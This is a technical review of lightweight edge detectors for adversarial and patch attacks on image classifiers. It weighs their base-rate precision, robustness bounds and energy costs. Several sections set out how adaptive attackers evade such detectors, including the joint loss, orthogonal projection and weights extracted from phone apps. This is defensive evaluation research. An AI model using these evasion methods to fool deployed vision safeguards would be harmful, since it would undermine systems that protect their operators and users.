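Moitra et al. and Zhong et al. tested their detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but adversarial images would rarely make up half of the input to a real camera or phone. Suppose 10,000 images arrive, 1% of them are adversarial, and the detector catches every attack but also flags 5% of clean images. It blocks 100 adversarial images and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 clean ones, so only about one in six blocked images is an attack.

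| Attack share | Adversarial images blocked | Clean images blocked | Share of blocked images that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 69% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |

The detector's true-positive rate, false-positive rate and AUC are the same in every row. But its F-score, which includes precision, falls from 97.6% when attacks make up 50% of images to 28.8% when they make up 1%, so the F-scores in both papers are a poor guide to everyday use. RobustEdge's threshold suggests a false-positive rate of 8%. At that rate and a 1% attack share, the detector would block 792 clean images for every 100 attacks.

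RobustEdge's results on CIFAR-100 show that if 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial, PGD at ε = 4/255 would cause 95 wrong answers in an undefended system. The detector prevents all 95, but it also lowers accuracy on the 9,900 clean images by three percentage points, losing 297 correct answers. It prevents as many attack errors as it loses correct answers only when about 3% of images are adversarial.

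An operator need not weigh the two kinds of loss equally. A wrong label chosen by an attacker can make a system unlock a door or miss a stop sign, while a blocked photograph may only need to be retaken. If the operator considers an attack error ten times as bad as a lost answer, the detector would break even if about 0.3% of images were attacks. Attacks are also unlikely to be spread evenly across devices. Most phones may never receive one, and every image blocked on those phones is a false alarm.

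### A classifier trained to resist attacks

An operator can also make the cloud classifier harder to fool, without running anything on the device. In adversarial training, the training program attacks each batch of images, usually with a few steps of PGD, and then adjusts the classifier's weights to label the attacked images correctly. The trained classifier returns a label for every image.

RobustBench, a public ranking of such classifiers, measures their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 ranked models, the newest of which dates from 2024. Since then, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) tried to improve the training by using some synthetic pictures from an image generator and steering the classifiers' internal features towards the generator's. In *Adversarial robustness does not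 entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of four strong ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 images. The table gives the best result from these sources for each image collection.

| Images | Budget ε | Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 95.1% | 72.0% |
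| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Bunzel | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Bunzel | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Huang and colleagues | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Reznik and colleagues | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the image collection and type of budget. A broader comparison found a loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, but it appears to judge at least one CIFAR-100 model against an accuracy measured on CIFAR-10, which would exaggerate the loss. RobustEdge loses less accuracy, at three points. However, the best robust CIFAR-100 classifier labels 75.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 62% for the undefended VGG19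 in RobustEdge's tests. The robust classifier is a much larger network, but size matters less in a data centre than on a phone.

An undetected error of 0% does not mean that the detector outperforms a robust classifier with an error of 55%, partly because the figures count different outcomes. Of 100 attacked CIFAR-100 images, the robust classifier labels about 45 correctly and 55 wrongly. RobustEdge blocks essentially all 100 when the attack is PGD, so the user gets no labels, right or wrong. Its undetected error is therefore zero, as it would be for a device that blocked every image.

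The attacks also differ. AutoAttack runs several methods against the robust classifier and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Moitra and colleagues tested each attack separately, aiming each at a network without the detector. Their figures therefore measure how well RobustEdge handles certain fixed attacks, while robust accuracy estimates how well a classifier handles the worst attack within the perturbation limit.

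### Putting detectors and robust classifiers on one scale

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts a system with a detector as robust on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either blocks or correctly labels every altered version within the budget ε. He proves that any system with a detector can be turned into a classifier without one that is at least as robust at half the budget, ε/2.

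For the proof, suppose the system is robust on an image up to ε = 16/255, and an attacker changes the image by at most 8/255. The new classifier first runs the original system and uses its label if it gives one. If the system blocks the image, the new classifier searches all images within 8/255 of it for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because the clean image lies within that distance and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 8/255 + 8/255 = 16/255 from the clean one, so the system must have labelled it correctly.

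The search would take far too long to use in practice, but it is useful for checking whether a detector's claimed results are plausible, because nobody has found a way to gain much robustness from slow computation alone. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, and researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

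RobustEdge fails the same check. On CIFAR-100 it keeps 59% accuracy on clean images and has no undetected errors under PGD at ε = 16/255. If that held for every attack within this budget, it would imply a classifier with 59% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, while the best in Bunzel's review reaches 44.8%. Even the AutoAttack result, with an undetected error of 13%, would imply at least 46%. So either RobustEdge's detector, which has 6,000 weights, could be used to build a classifier more robust than any in the review, or some attack within the budget evades it.

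FAB is already a strong candidate for such an attack. The 2022 detector had an undetected error of 92% against it, so if FAB's changes stayed within the budget, that system was robust on at most 8% of images. The standard version of AutoAttack runs FAB only on images that the two versions of PGD have failed to break. Against an ordinary classifier almost none are left, so AutoAttack hardly tests a detector against FAB. Tramèr's check does not extend to EdgeShield because patch size is not the kind of distance the proof requires.

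A robust classifier is trained to withstand changes up to a chosen budget, and images outside that budget can still cause errors. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. On the pictures designed to set it against another model, each classifier matched people's choice between two labels only 49% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of other people matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Adversarial training also requires control over the classifier. A company that rents a model from a cloud provider lacks that control, but it can still use an edge detector, which works with any classifier.

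RobustEdge could complement a robust classifier, because it is best at catching large perturbations, while robust classifiers cope best with small ones. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' best model labelled 91.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255 and 72.0% at 8/255. A detector in front of such a model would block many of the large perturbations, so those that reached the classifier would mostly be small. Moitra and colleagues tested RobustEdge only with classifiers trained on clean images, so the benefit of combining it with a robust classifier is still unmeasured.

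## Attackers who know about the detector

The published tests of RobustEdge and EdgeShield used attack images made without taking the detector into account, so they don't show whether an attacker can remove the trace that the detector picks up and still fool the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries to do both.

An ordinary attack looks for a small change δ that produces a wrong label. An adaptive attack adds the detection score D to the search. In the notation of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it minimises

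‖δ‖ + c · [f(x + δ) + g(x + δ)],

where f reaches zero once the classifier gives the attacker's class, and g = max(D(x + δ) − τ, 0) reaches zero once the score is no higher than the detector's threshold τ. When both terms are zero, the image passes the detector and the classifier gets it wrong.

Suppose an ordinary attack on the banana photograph produces "toaster" with 99% confidence and a detection score of 0.80, and the threshold is 0.50. The attacker doesn't need 99%, because the server returns the class with the highest confidence. With an adaptive attack, the attacker could accept 55% confidence in order to bring the detection score down to 0.45, which is below the threshold.

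How well a detector works depends on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's exact parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

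### Ten detectors under attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. Against a perfect-knowledge attacker, five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. The table covers four of the ten, and its last column compares the average L2 size of the perturbation with the size that fools the same kind of classifier without a detector.

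| Detector | Images | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% detected | Evades it with changes 10% larger |
| Separate network that takes the image as input | MNIST | 98% detected | Evades it with changes 13% larger |
| Metzen and colleagues' attached detector | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false positives | Evades it with changes 34% larger |
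| Test for unusual activations in the last hidden layer | MNIST | Detects the attack | Evades it with changes 86% larger |

The separate network is the closest of these to RobustEdge, because it needs only the image. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attackers who didn't know about it, since it had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of Carlini-Wagner images. The changes that defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector were still invisible to the eye. The activation test forced attackers to make changes that people might begin to notice, but only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more normal than the originals.

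One detector relied mostly on a quirk of the MNIST test images, although it had seemed to exploit a general property of adversarial images. Pixels at the border of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks make them slightly positive. An attacker could avoid this difference by leaving the border pixels unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

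A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a detector is secure. One of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images whose answers varied. It still caught 60% of adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. That attack fell short because it relied on a score that can vary by orders of magnitude, so no single value of c balanced the two goals. An attack with a better objective defeated this detector too.

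The same difficulty continued to mislead designers of later defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 13 defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues found that one reason such tests fail is that an attack meant to fool both the classifier and the detector often goes too far towards one goal and does worse on the other.

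Bryniarski and colleagues removed the part of each attack step that would change the detection score. Suppose the best step for fooling the classifier changes two pixels by 3 and 4 units, and the detection score depends only on the first pixel. Changing only the second pixel, by 4 units, still makes progress against the classifier without changing the score. With this method, they reduced the detection rate of four recent detectors to 0% while the classifiers got every attacked image wrong.

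### What Tramèr's theorem implies for a small detector

Tramèr showed how to turn any detector system that is robust up to a budget ε into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, though this classifier is usually far too slow to run. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector system robust up to ε. For example, suppose a classifier labels a banana photograph correctly under every change of up to 8/255. The new system gives each image this classifier's label, but blocks the image if the classifier would label any other image within 8/255 of it differently.

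An attacker now changes the photograph by 16/255 and wants the system to accept it as "toaster". The system does so only if the classifier labels every image within 8/255 of the altered photograph "toaster". The midpoint between the altered photograph and the original is one of these images, but it is also within 8/255 of the original, so the classifier labels it "banana" and the system blocks the attack.

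This protection also blocks clean images that lie too close to another class, so the system's accuracy on clean images can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack. For the best CIFAR-100 classifier in Bunzel's review, that would be 44.8%.

Published results for defences with mathematical guarantees are close to what the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 39% guaranteed accuracy at ε = 4/255 implies a detector system with 39% at 8/255, and the best published one reached 37%. At twice those budgets, the implied accuracy was 33% and the best published result was 32%. Claims for detectors without guarantees were often much higher. The claimed accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9, when the best classifier reached only 30% at half that budget. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

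The theorem doesn't rule out a 12-kilobyte detector that recognises ordinary FGSM or PGD images, because it concerns systems that withstand every change within a budget. It also covers the detector and the classifier together, so a tiny detector in front of a robust classifier could form a robust system, with the classifier providing most of the robustness. Nor does the theorem provide a practical way to find an image that evades a particular detector.

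Whether a detector's claimed robustness is implausible depends on the attack budget. If RobustEdge's undetected error of zero for PGD at 4/255 held for every attack of that size, it would imply a CIFAR-100 classifier with 59% accuracy at 2/255. That is believable because the best classifier in Bunzel's review scores 75.1% on clean images and 44.8% at 8/255, so its accuracy at 2/255 must lie between those figures.

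At 16/255, however, the same claim fails Tramèr's check. According to Tramèr, the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power. It would be surprising if a detector with 6,000 weights, trained on 50,000 pictures, overcame that limit.

### What the edge detectors' own tests assumed

In Moitra and colleagues' "white-box" tests, the attacker has "complete knowledge of the model and its parameters", where "the model" is the network used to generate the detector's training attacks. No attack tried to lower the energy of the detector's layers. Carlini and Wagner would call this a zero-knowledge attacker, meaning one who is unaware of the detector.

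The same group used "white-box" differently in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*. It generated the white-box attack images with a VGG19, the same type of network as the classifier, but trained the detector on attacks against a ResNet18. The group notes that the term refers only to how it generated the attacks. None of these attacks targeted the detector either.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that an attacker knows both the classifier and their defence, PatchBlock, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks may weaken it. But they tested only three standard patches, none of them optimised against PatchBlock. Optimising a patch this way with gradients would be difficult because PatchBlock's outlier search divides windows with yes-or-no cuts, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the result of every cut the same. An attacker might instead use random search, as Square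 Attack does, or train a smooth imitation of the defence and use its gradients.

EdgeShield would be easier to target, because anyone can download the VGG-16 layers it uses. Only the threshold could be secret, and an attacker who didn't know it could still aim for a score typical of clean photographs.

### Can an attacker steer a very sensitive detector?

RobustEdge and its predecessor recognise attacks by magnifying small changes in the pixels. Neither paper tested whether this also makes the detectors easy to manipulate, but their design gives some indication.

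The detector's high sensitivity to small changes can also help an attacker. The first layer's training targets require filter weights so large that changing each pixel value by one step out of 255 can move a filter's output by about 0.1, as much as the entire energy target for a clean image.

The first layer's energy is also easy to minimise. It is an average of absolute values of weighted sums of the pixels, so it is convex and every local minimum is a global one. Standard methods can find the lowest first-layer energy within any L∞ budget. The energies of later layers are not convex, but an attacker can still compute their gradients.

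A filter might multiply three neighbouring pixels by −1, 2 and −1. If their values are 100, 104 and 102, the output is −100 + 208 − 102 = 6. Lowering the middle value to 101 makes the output zero. Raising all three original values by 8 leaves the output at 6, so this filter does not respond to a smooth change. Because the energy is an average over the whole image, an attacker could remove some natural texture in one place to offset the energy that a suspicious pattern adds in another.

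However, the detector's first layer turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image into more than 7,000 outputs, so a change to the image can hardly avoid affecting at least one filter. The attacker needs smooth or mutually compensating changes that also fool the classifier, and for some images there may be none within the allowed perturbation size. A detector that responds to almost any change leaves the attacker fewer options than one that responds to few.

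Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't determine whether an attacker can evade the detector. The attacker needs a change that affects the classifier's answer but barely affects the energy. FAB, the minimal-change attack that mostly got past the 2022 detector, produced such changes without taking the energy into account. An attack designed to lower the energy would probably do at least as well, and could also use larger perturbations.

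### Adaptive tests in 2026

Researchers have recently tested three other detectors against attackers who know about them. One is GraphRectify, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained on attacks that targeted only the classifier. It had an average AUC of 0.877 against attacks that gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and making the detector classify the image as clean. With a budget of 8/255, these joint attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%.

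That average may be too favourable. The AUC was 0.836 against a single FGSM step, 0.874 against 20 steps of PGD and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. Longer attacks should evade a detector better, so the rising AUC is suspicious. The classifier's loss can keep growing after the label is already wrong, and an attack with fixed weights may keep increasing that loss at the expense of evading the detector. This would be the imbalance that Bryniarski and colleagues described.

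Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a detector on attacks aimed at the detector. They placed a second network, the verifier, beside the classifier. The detection score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "toaster" and the verifier assigns that label a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.90. Thresholds set on clean images kept the false-positive rate between 5.1% and 5.6%.

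The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. Its training images fool both the classifier and the current version of the verifier, and they produce activations typical of the class the attacker wants. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these activations signatures. The verifier learns to give each training image its original label, and it does not need the signatures after training.

The test used only attack images that fooled the classifier and measured how many passed the detector. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, 51% to 57% passed, depending on the image collection. Four simpler detectors let through 97% to 100% when the attacker targeted them directly. One of the four uses the classifier's activations, as GraphRectify does, so its failure is another reason to doubt GraphRectify's score.

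The verifier was not trained on changes measured by L2 distance, and it was much weaker against some of them. At an L2 budget of 3.0, about 95% of successful attacks passed the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number images. On STL-10, which has larger photographs, 38% passed.

Most of the benefit came from training against an attacker who targets the verifier. Without it, the share of attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures mainly helped the verifier label clean images correctly, and a version without them detected L∞ attacks slightly better. RobustEdge learned only from fixed PGD images, so training it against an attacker who targets the detector would be an obvious experiment, although its 6,000 weights may be too few to learn from such training.

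Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, judge a batch of images together. They measure how widely the activations spread across the batch and how unstable each image's activations become when they add random noise, then compare both measures with those of known clean images. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean batches raise an alarm.

With ordinary PGD at ε = 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images. An attacker who also tried to minimise USAD's score reduced the detection rate to 81.8%, but with 20 images per batch it was 99.8%. The measure of spread was easy to defeat when used alone, and its detection rate for ten images fell from 100% to 18.6%. The rate for the measure of instability fell only from 48.6% to 38.8%, probably because an attacker can't easily make an adversarial image stable and still have it misclassified.

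Those batches contained only adversarial images. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, USAD detected only 35% of batches, even with ordinary PGD. The test would therefore be of little use for a camera that receives one adversarial image among hundreds of normal ones. It is better suited to an account that submits many adversarial images in a row.

| Detector | Adaptive attack | Result | What has to run |
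|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRectify | L∞, 8/255 | AUC of 0.877 | The old and new classifiers, plus the detector |
| Signature-guided verifier | L∞, 8/255 | 51–57% of successful attacks pass | The classifier and a second network of similar size |
| Signature-guided verifier | L2, 3.0 | 38–96% of successful attacks pass | The classifier and a second network of similar size |
| USAD, batches of 10 | L∞, 4/255 | 81.8% of adversarial batches detected | Most of the classifier, several times per image |

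None of the three could replace RobustEdge on a small device. The main tests of the verifier used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, nearly 2,000 times as many as RobustEdge. A modern phone could run a network that size, but all three are attached detectors, so if the classifier is in the cloud, the image would have to leave the phone before they could check it.

### What an attacker may lack

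Keeping the detector's weights secret gave little protection when Carlini and Wagner tested the type of detector that Metzen and colleagues proposed. They trained two detectors on separate halves of MNIST, created adversarial images to fool one, and tried them on the other. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the second detector, 84% of the attacks succeeded. Making the perturbations 28% larger raised this to 98%.

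The detector's weights may not stay secret on an edge device, because anyone who buys the phone or camera has a copy of the detector. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, analysed 46,753 popular mobile apps. Of those that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 41% did not protect the models, so anyone could copy them from the installation file. The researchers used simple techniques to extract models from 66% of the apps that did protect them.

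A 12-kilobyte detector could fit in the protected memory that many phone processors have, which would make it harder to copy. The phone's owner could still feed it images and watch whether the phone transmits them. Each image gives the owner a yes-or-no answer, which is enough for a decision-based attack, and the cloud provider doesn't see the blocked images.

An attacker is more likely to lack access to the cloud classifier than to the detector. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the attacker had the classifier but not the detector. Without the classifier's weights, an attacker would typically rely on adversarial images made against another model, which generally need larger perturbations. On MNIST, attacks that transferred between two undefended classifiers 98% of the time had an average L2 size of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for direct attacks.

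The best argument for a detector like RobustEdge is probably that larger perturbations are harder to hide from it. Jia and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 against commercial models, well within the range where RobustEdge catches nearly all ordinary PGD images. An adaptive attacker would have to make images that transfer to an unknown classifier and also keep the detector's energy low. Each goal restricts the other, but how much is unknown, because the transferred attacks that Moitra and colleagues tested were not designed to keep the energy low.

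A physical patch has to fool the classifier and evade the detector under changing viewing conditions, using only colours a printer can reproduce. But the two goals don't directly conflict, because EdgeShield measures texture in an early layer, while the classifier's output is computed from much later ones. A photograph of a real toaster produces strong evidence for "toaster" without necessarily having unusual texture, so a patch that looks more like a natural object might evade EdgeShield.

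The extra work will deter some attackers, especially those who download a standard attack program. It matters less when one success is valuable or when many people can reuse the attack. A patch takes effort to design, but once it works, anyone can print it and use it against every device with the same detector. An operator could give each device a differently trained detector, since RobustEdge is quick to train, but Carlini and Wagner's transfer results suggest that many attacks would still work on the other devices.

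## Latency, traffic and energy

A detector that stops only careless attackers might still be worth running if it saved more energy and traffic than it used. Moitra et al. and Zhong et al. both give such savings as a reason to run detection on the device. However, the detector has to examine every image and saves energy and traffic only when it blocks one.

### The cost of one image

Let T be the energy the device uses to send an image, C the energy the cloud uses to classify it, and D the energy of one detection. Without a detector, an image costs T + C. With one, it costs on average

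D + (1 − b) · (T + C),

where b is the share of images that the detector blocks. If a is the attack share, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

b = a · t + (1 − a) · f.

The second part of b consists of clean images blocked by mistake. These save energy too, but so would a camera that threw away every tenth picture. If only blocked attacks count as savings, the detector pays for itself when

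a > D / (t · (T + C)).

An owner who cares only about the device's battery can leave out C. The break-even attack share is then D/T for a detector that catches every attack and 2D/T for one that catches half of them.

### RobustEdge on a Raspberry Pi

Moitra and colleagues ran their 16-bit detector on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, which sent CIFAR-100 images over Wi-Fi to a remote graphics card. Detection raised the current by 120 milliamps and took 0.3, 0.6 or 1.3 milliseconds, depending on which of the three layers made the decision. Sending an image took 3.5 milliseconds and 160 milliamps. At the 12 volts they list for the power supply, sending one image uses

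12 V × 0.16 A × 3.5 ms = 6.72 mJ.

| Layer that decides | Detection time | Detection energy | Share of the energy for sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 ms | 0.43 mJ | 6% |
| 2 | 0.6 ms | 0.86 mJ | 13% |
| 3 | 1.3 ms | 1.87 mJ | 28% |

The last column is also the share of images that must be attacks for the detector to save as much energy as it uses. If every image needed all three layers, for example, that share would be 28%.

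Most images exit earlier. In a test with equal numbers of clean and PGD images, early exits cut detection energy by 66%, to about 0.64 mJ per image, or just under 10% of the energy used to send it. Clean images take longer on average because the first layer's limits leave about 35% of them undecided. Their average is between 0.49 and 0.65 milliseconds, depending on how similarly the layers rank them. When nearly all images are clean, detection therefore uses 10% to 14% as much energy as sending. If one image in a hundred is an attack, the Pi uses at least ten times as much energy on detection as it saves by blocking attacks.

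The 12-volt figure is probably a mistake, since a Raspberry Pi 4 normally runs on 5 volts. Before detection started, the Pi drew about 437 milliamps, which would be 5.2 watts at 12 volts and 2.2 watts at 5. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of cameras that measure cucumbers, gives 2.52 watts for an idle Raspberry Pi 4. A lower voltage would reduce all the energies in the table by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.

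A Pi that sends one picture per second uses about 2,500 mJ each second just to stay on, and at most 7 mJ to send the picture. Even if every picture were an attack and the detector blocked them all, total energy use would fall by less than 0.3%. The savings matter only on a device that sleeps between pictures or sends a lot of them.

### What the ratios of 25 and 166 count

Moitra and colleagues also simulated a custom 45-nanometre chip for the detector. The chip reads the detector's weights from main memory once and keeps them in a small cache. This saves energy because reading 16 bits from main memory takes 184 picojoules, compared with 10 from the cache and 0.92 for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. They attribute the detector's much higher energy use on the Pi to frequent reads from main memory.

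The RobustEdge paper reports that its detector needs 25 times less detection energy than the attached detector by Sterneck and colleagues, and 64 times less than the one by Metzen and colleagues. These two need only 6.4 and 17 times as many operations as RobustEdge, which leaves a factor of about four in each case. Early exits, which save about a factor of three, probably explain much of it. The savings do not extend to every earlier detector, since DetectX needs fewer operations than RobustEdge. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* claims 10 to 100 times fewer operations than all prior work, but its own table lists an older detector with 477,000 operations, slightly fewer than the 500,000 for its new one.

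The ratios of 25 and 64, like the weight counts, include classifier layers that the cloud runs anyway, so they overstate the extra energy that detection uses.

The other headline figure is that detection on the device makes the whole system more than 166 times as energy-efficient as detection in the cloud. The test used 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images, and sending one takes 6.8 mJ according to a Wi-Fi power model from 2012. A system that detects attacks in the cloud sends all 20,000 images, for 136 joules. RobustEdge still has to send the clean ones, for 68 joules. If it uses X joules for detection and the cloud detector uses 25X, the ratio of the totals is

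(136 + 25X) / (68 + X).

This is 2 when X is very small and approaches 25 as X grows, so it can never reach 166. Replacing 25 with 64 doesn't help, because the limit is then 64.

Moitra and colleagues do not break the figure down, but it makes sense if they left out the energy for sending clean images. The comparison is then between the cost of sending attacks and detecting them in the cloud, and the cost of detection on the device:

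(68 + 25X) / X = 166, which gives X = 0.48 joules.

Spread over 20,000 images, that total is about 24 microjoules per detection. This is plausible, since a full pass through the three layers takes about 6.1 million multiplications for a CIFAR image, or 5.6 microjoules at the chip's energy per multiplication, not counting memory reads. With the clean images included, the system uses about 68 joules instead of 148, a 2.2-fold reduction. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the test's unusually high share of attacks, 50%.

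The chip's efficiency matters when attacks are rare. Detection takes 24 microjoules, or 0.35% of the energy needed to send an image, so the chip breaks even on energy when about one image in 280 is an attack, compared with roughly one in ten for the Pi.

### Traffic when most images are clean

Traffic is easier to calculate because detection sends no data. The table is based on a hypothetical detector that catches every attack and wrongly blocks 5% of clean images.

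| Attack share | Traffic saved | Saved by blocking attacks | Saved by blocking clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 2.5% |

If 1% of pictures are adversarial, a device that screens 10,000 pictures of 20 kilobytes each sends about 188 megabytes to the cloud instead of 200. Clean pictures that the user wanted classified account for 10 of the 12 megabytes saved. If users retake those pictures until the detector accepts them, the saving falls to 2 megabytes, and the device must run the detector on every extra attempt.

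On the Pi, detection uses more energy than blocking images saves, even if blocked clean images count towards the savings. Blocking 6% of images saves 6% of the energy for sending, but detection adds 10% to 14%. The simulated chip would have a net saving of about 5.6%, mostly because it sends fewer clean images.

### The cost of detecting patches

Zhong and colleagues timed EdgeShield on a graphics card, a desktop processor and the Apple M2 chip used in laptops and tablets. They compared the detector's two layers with the full VGG-16.

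| Processor | Time, detector | Time, full VGG-16 | Energy, detector | Energy, full VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 1.08 ms | 2.89 ms | 282 mJ | 976 mJ |
| Intel Core i9 | 9.48 ms | 58.56 ms | 995 mJ | 7,088 mJ |
| Apple M2 | 25.83 ms | 98.79 ms | 175 mJ | 392 mJ |

The two layers hold about 0.03% of VGG-16's weights but account for about an eighth of its computation, because they process the image at full resolution. A speed-up of three to six times is therefore about as expected.

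Across all the networks tested, the speed-up ranged from 2.46 to 30.04 times. The highest figure comes from running MobileNetV2's first layer, a less reliable detector, on the M2. The complete MobileNetV2 took 154 milliseconds on the M2, longer than VGG-16, although it is designed to need far less computation. The software probably ran the complete network inefficiently, which would inflate the speed-up.

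Zhong and colleagues chose the full network as the baseline because earlier patch detectors have to run one. For a camera that would otherwise send its pictures unchecked, the relevant baseline is sending them by radio. None of the three processors resembles one found in a small camera, and there are no measurements on a phone or microcontroller.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on two Nvidia edge computers for robots and cameras, the Jetson Orin and the smaller Jetson Orin Nano. Repairing an image of 224 by 224 pixels took about 0.20 seconds on the Orin and 0.32 on the Nano. Classification took 0.05 to 0.11 seconds, so the repair took between two and four times as long. For images of 416 by 416 pixels, the repair time rose to about 0.77 seconds on the Orin and 1.37 on the Nano, growing slightly faster than the number of pixels.

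PatchBlock can repair images on one processor while the graphics processor classifies earlier ones, and the paper suggests preparing two to four images at once to keep both busy. This can increase the number of images processed per second, but each image must still be repaired before it is classified.

The paper's energy estimates, based on a laptop's power sensors, are 15.83 joules per batch for PatchBlock, 20.57 for ODDR and 48.87 for JEDI, another defence. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, a Jetson running a different vision task at its 15-watt setting drew about 10 watts on average. At that power, 0.32 seconds of repair would use about 3.2 joules per image. PatchBlock does not block any images, so it would not reduce transmission to a cloud classifier.

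### Larger images

RobustEdge's measurements use images of 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many pixels, and the detector's filters have to process all of them. If the time grows in proportion, detection on the Pi would take about 22 milliseconds on average, and 64 when all three layers run.

The energy needed to send an image grows more slowly than its pixel count, partly because each transmission uses a fixed amount of energy regardless of size. *Adaptive AI Task Partitioning and Safe Offloading in Heterogeneous Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Deng, Butkus and colleagues, 2026) models transmission time as a fixed overhead plus the file size divided by the connection speed. Energy seems to follow a similar pattern in Moitra and colleagues' figures, where a TinyImagenet picture has four times the pixels of a CIFAR picture but takes only twice the energy to send (13.6 mJ versus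 6.8 mJ). A straight line through these two values gives a fixed 4.5 mJ per image plus 0.74 mJ per kilobyte.

Compression has a larger effect. An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 151 kilobytes, but a JPEG might take up 20. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026) sent camera frames of that size to a data centre in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*. The detector has to process every pixel however small the file is. Sending the JPEG would take about 19 mJ and detection on the Pi would take 31 mJ, so detection would use more energy than it saved even if every image were an attack.

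Running the detector on a shrunken copy would reduce the cost, but shrinking can smooth away the fine-grained changes that RobustEdge responds to.

Including the cloud's energy changes the balance again, but measurements of that energy differ widely. Deng and colleagues measured 37 mJ for classifying one image with VGG-16 on an RTX 4070 Ti graphics card, whereas Zhong and colleagues measured 976 mJ on an RTX 3090. Given the running times, these figures imply average power of 32 and 338 watts, respectively. A graphics card under heavy load usually draws far more than 32 watts, so the 37 mJ figure may omit part of the energy.

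The table gives the share of images that must be adversarial for each detector to break even, assuming that images are 224 by 224 pixels and the detector catches every attack. "Never" means that checking an image uses more resources than blocking one saves.

| What a blocked image saves | RobustEdge on the Pi (31 mJ) | RobustEdge on the simulated chip (1.2 mJ) | EdgeShield on the M2 (175 mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
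| Sending a 20-kilobyte JPEG (19 mJ) | Never | 6% | Never |
| Sending the uncompressed picture (116 mJ) | 27% | 1% | Never |
| Sending the JPEG and running VGG-16, lower figure (56 mJ) | 55% | 2% | Never |
| Sending the JPEG and running VGG-16, higher figure (995 mJ) | 3% | 0.1% | 18% |

These estimates are rough because they combine different devices and methods. But they show that the energy saved by not running an energy-intensive cloud model can justify detection when the energy saved on transmission alone cannot. Sharma and colleagues measured 1.66 joules per image for YOLO11x, a large object detector. At that figure, the break-even shares would be even lower. In that case, the cloud operator gets most of the saving, while detection uses the phone owner's battery.

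### Faster and slower links

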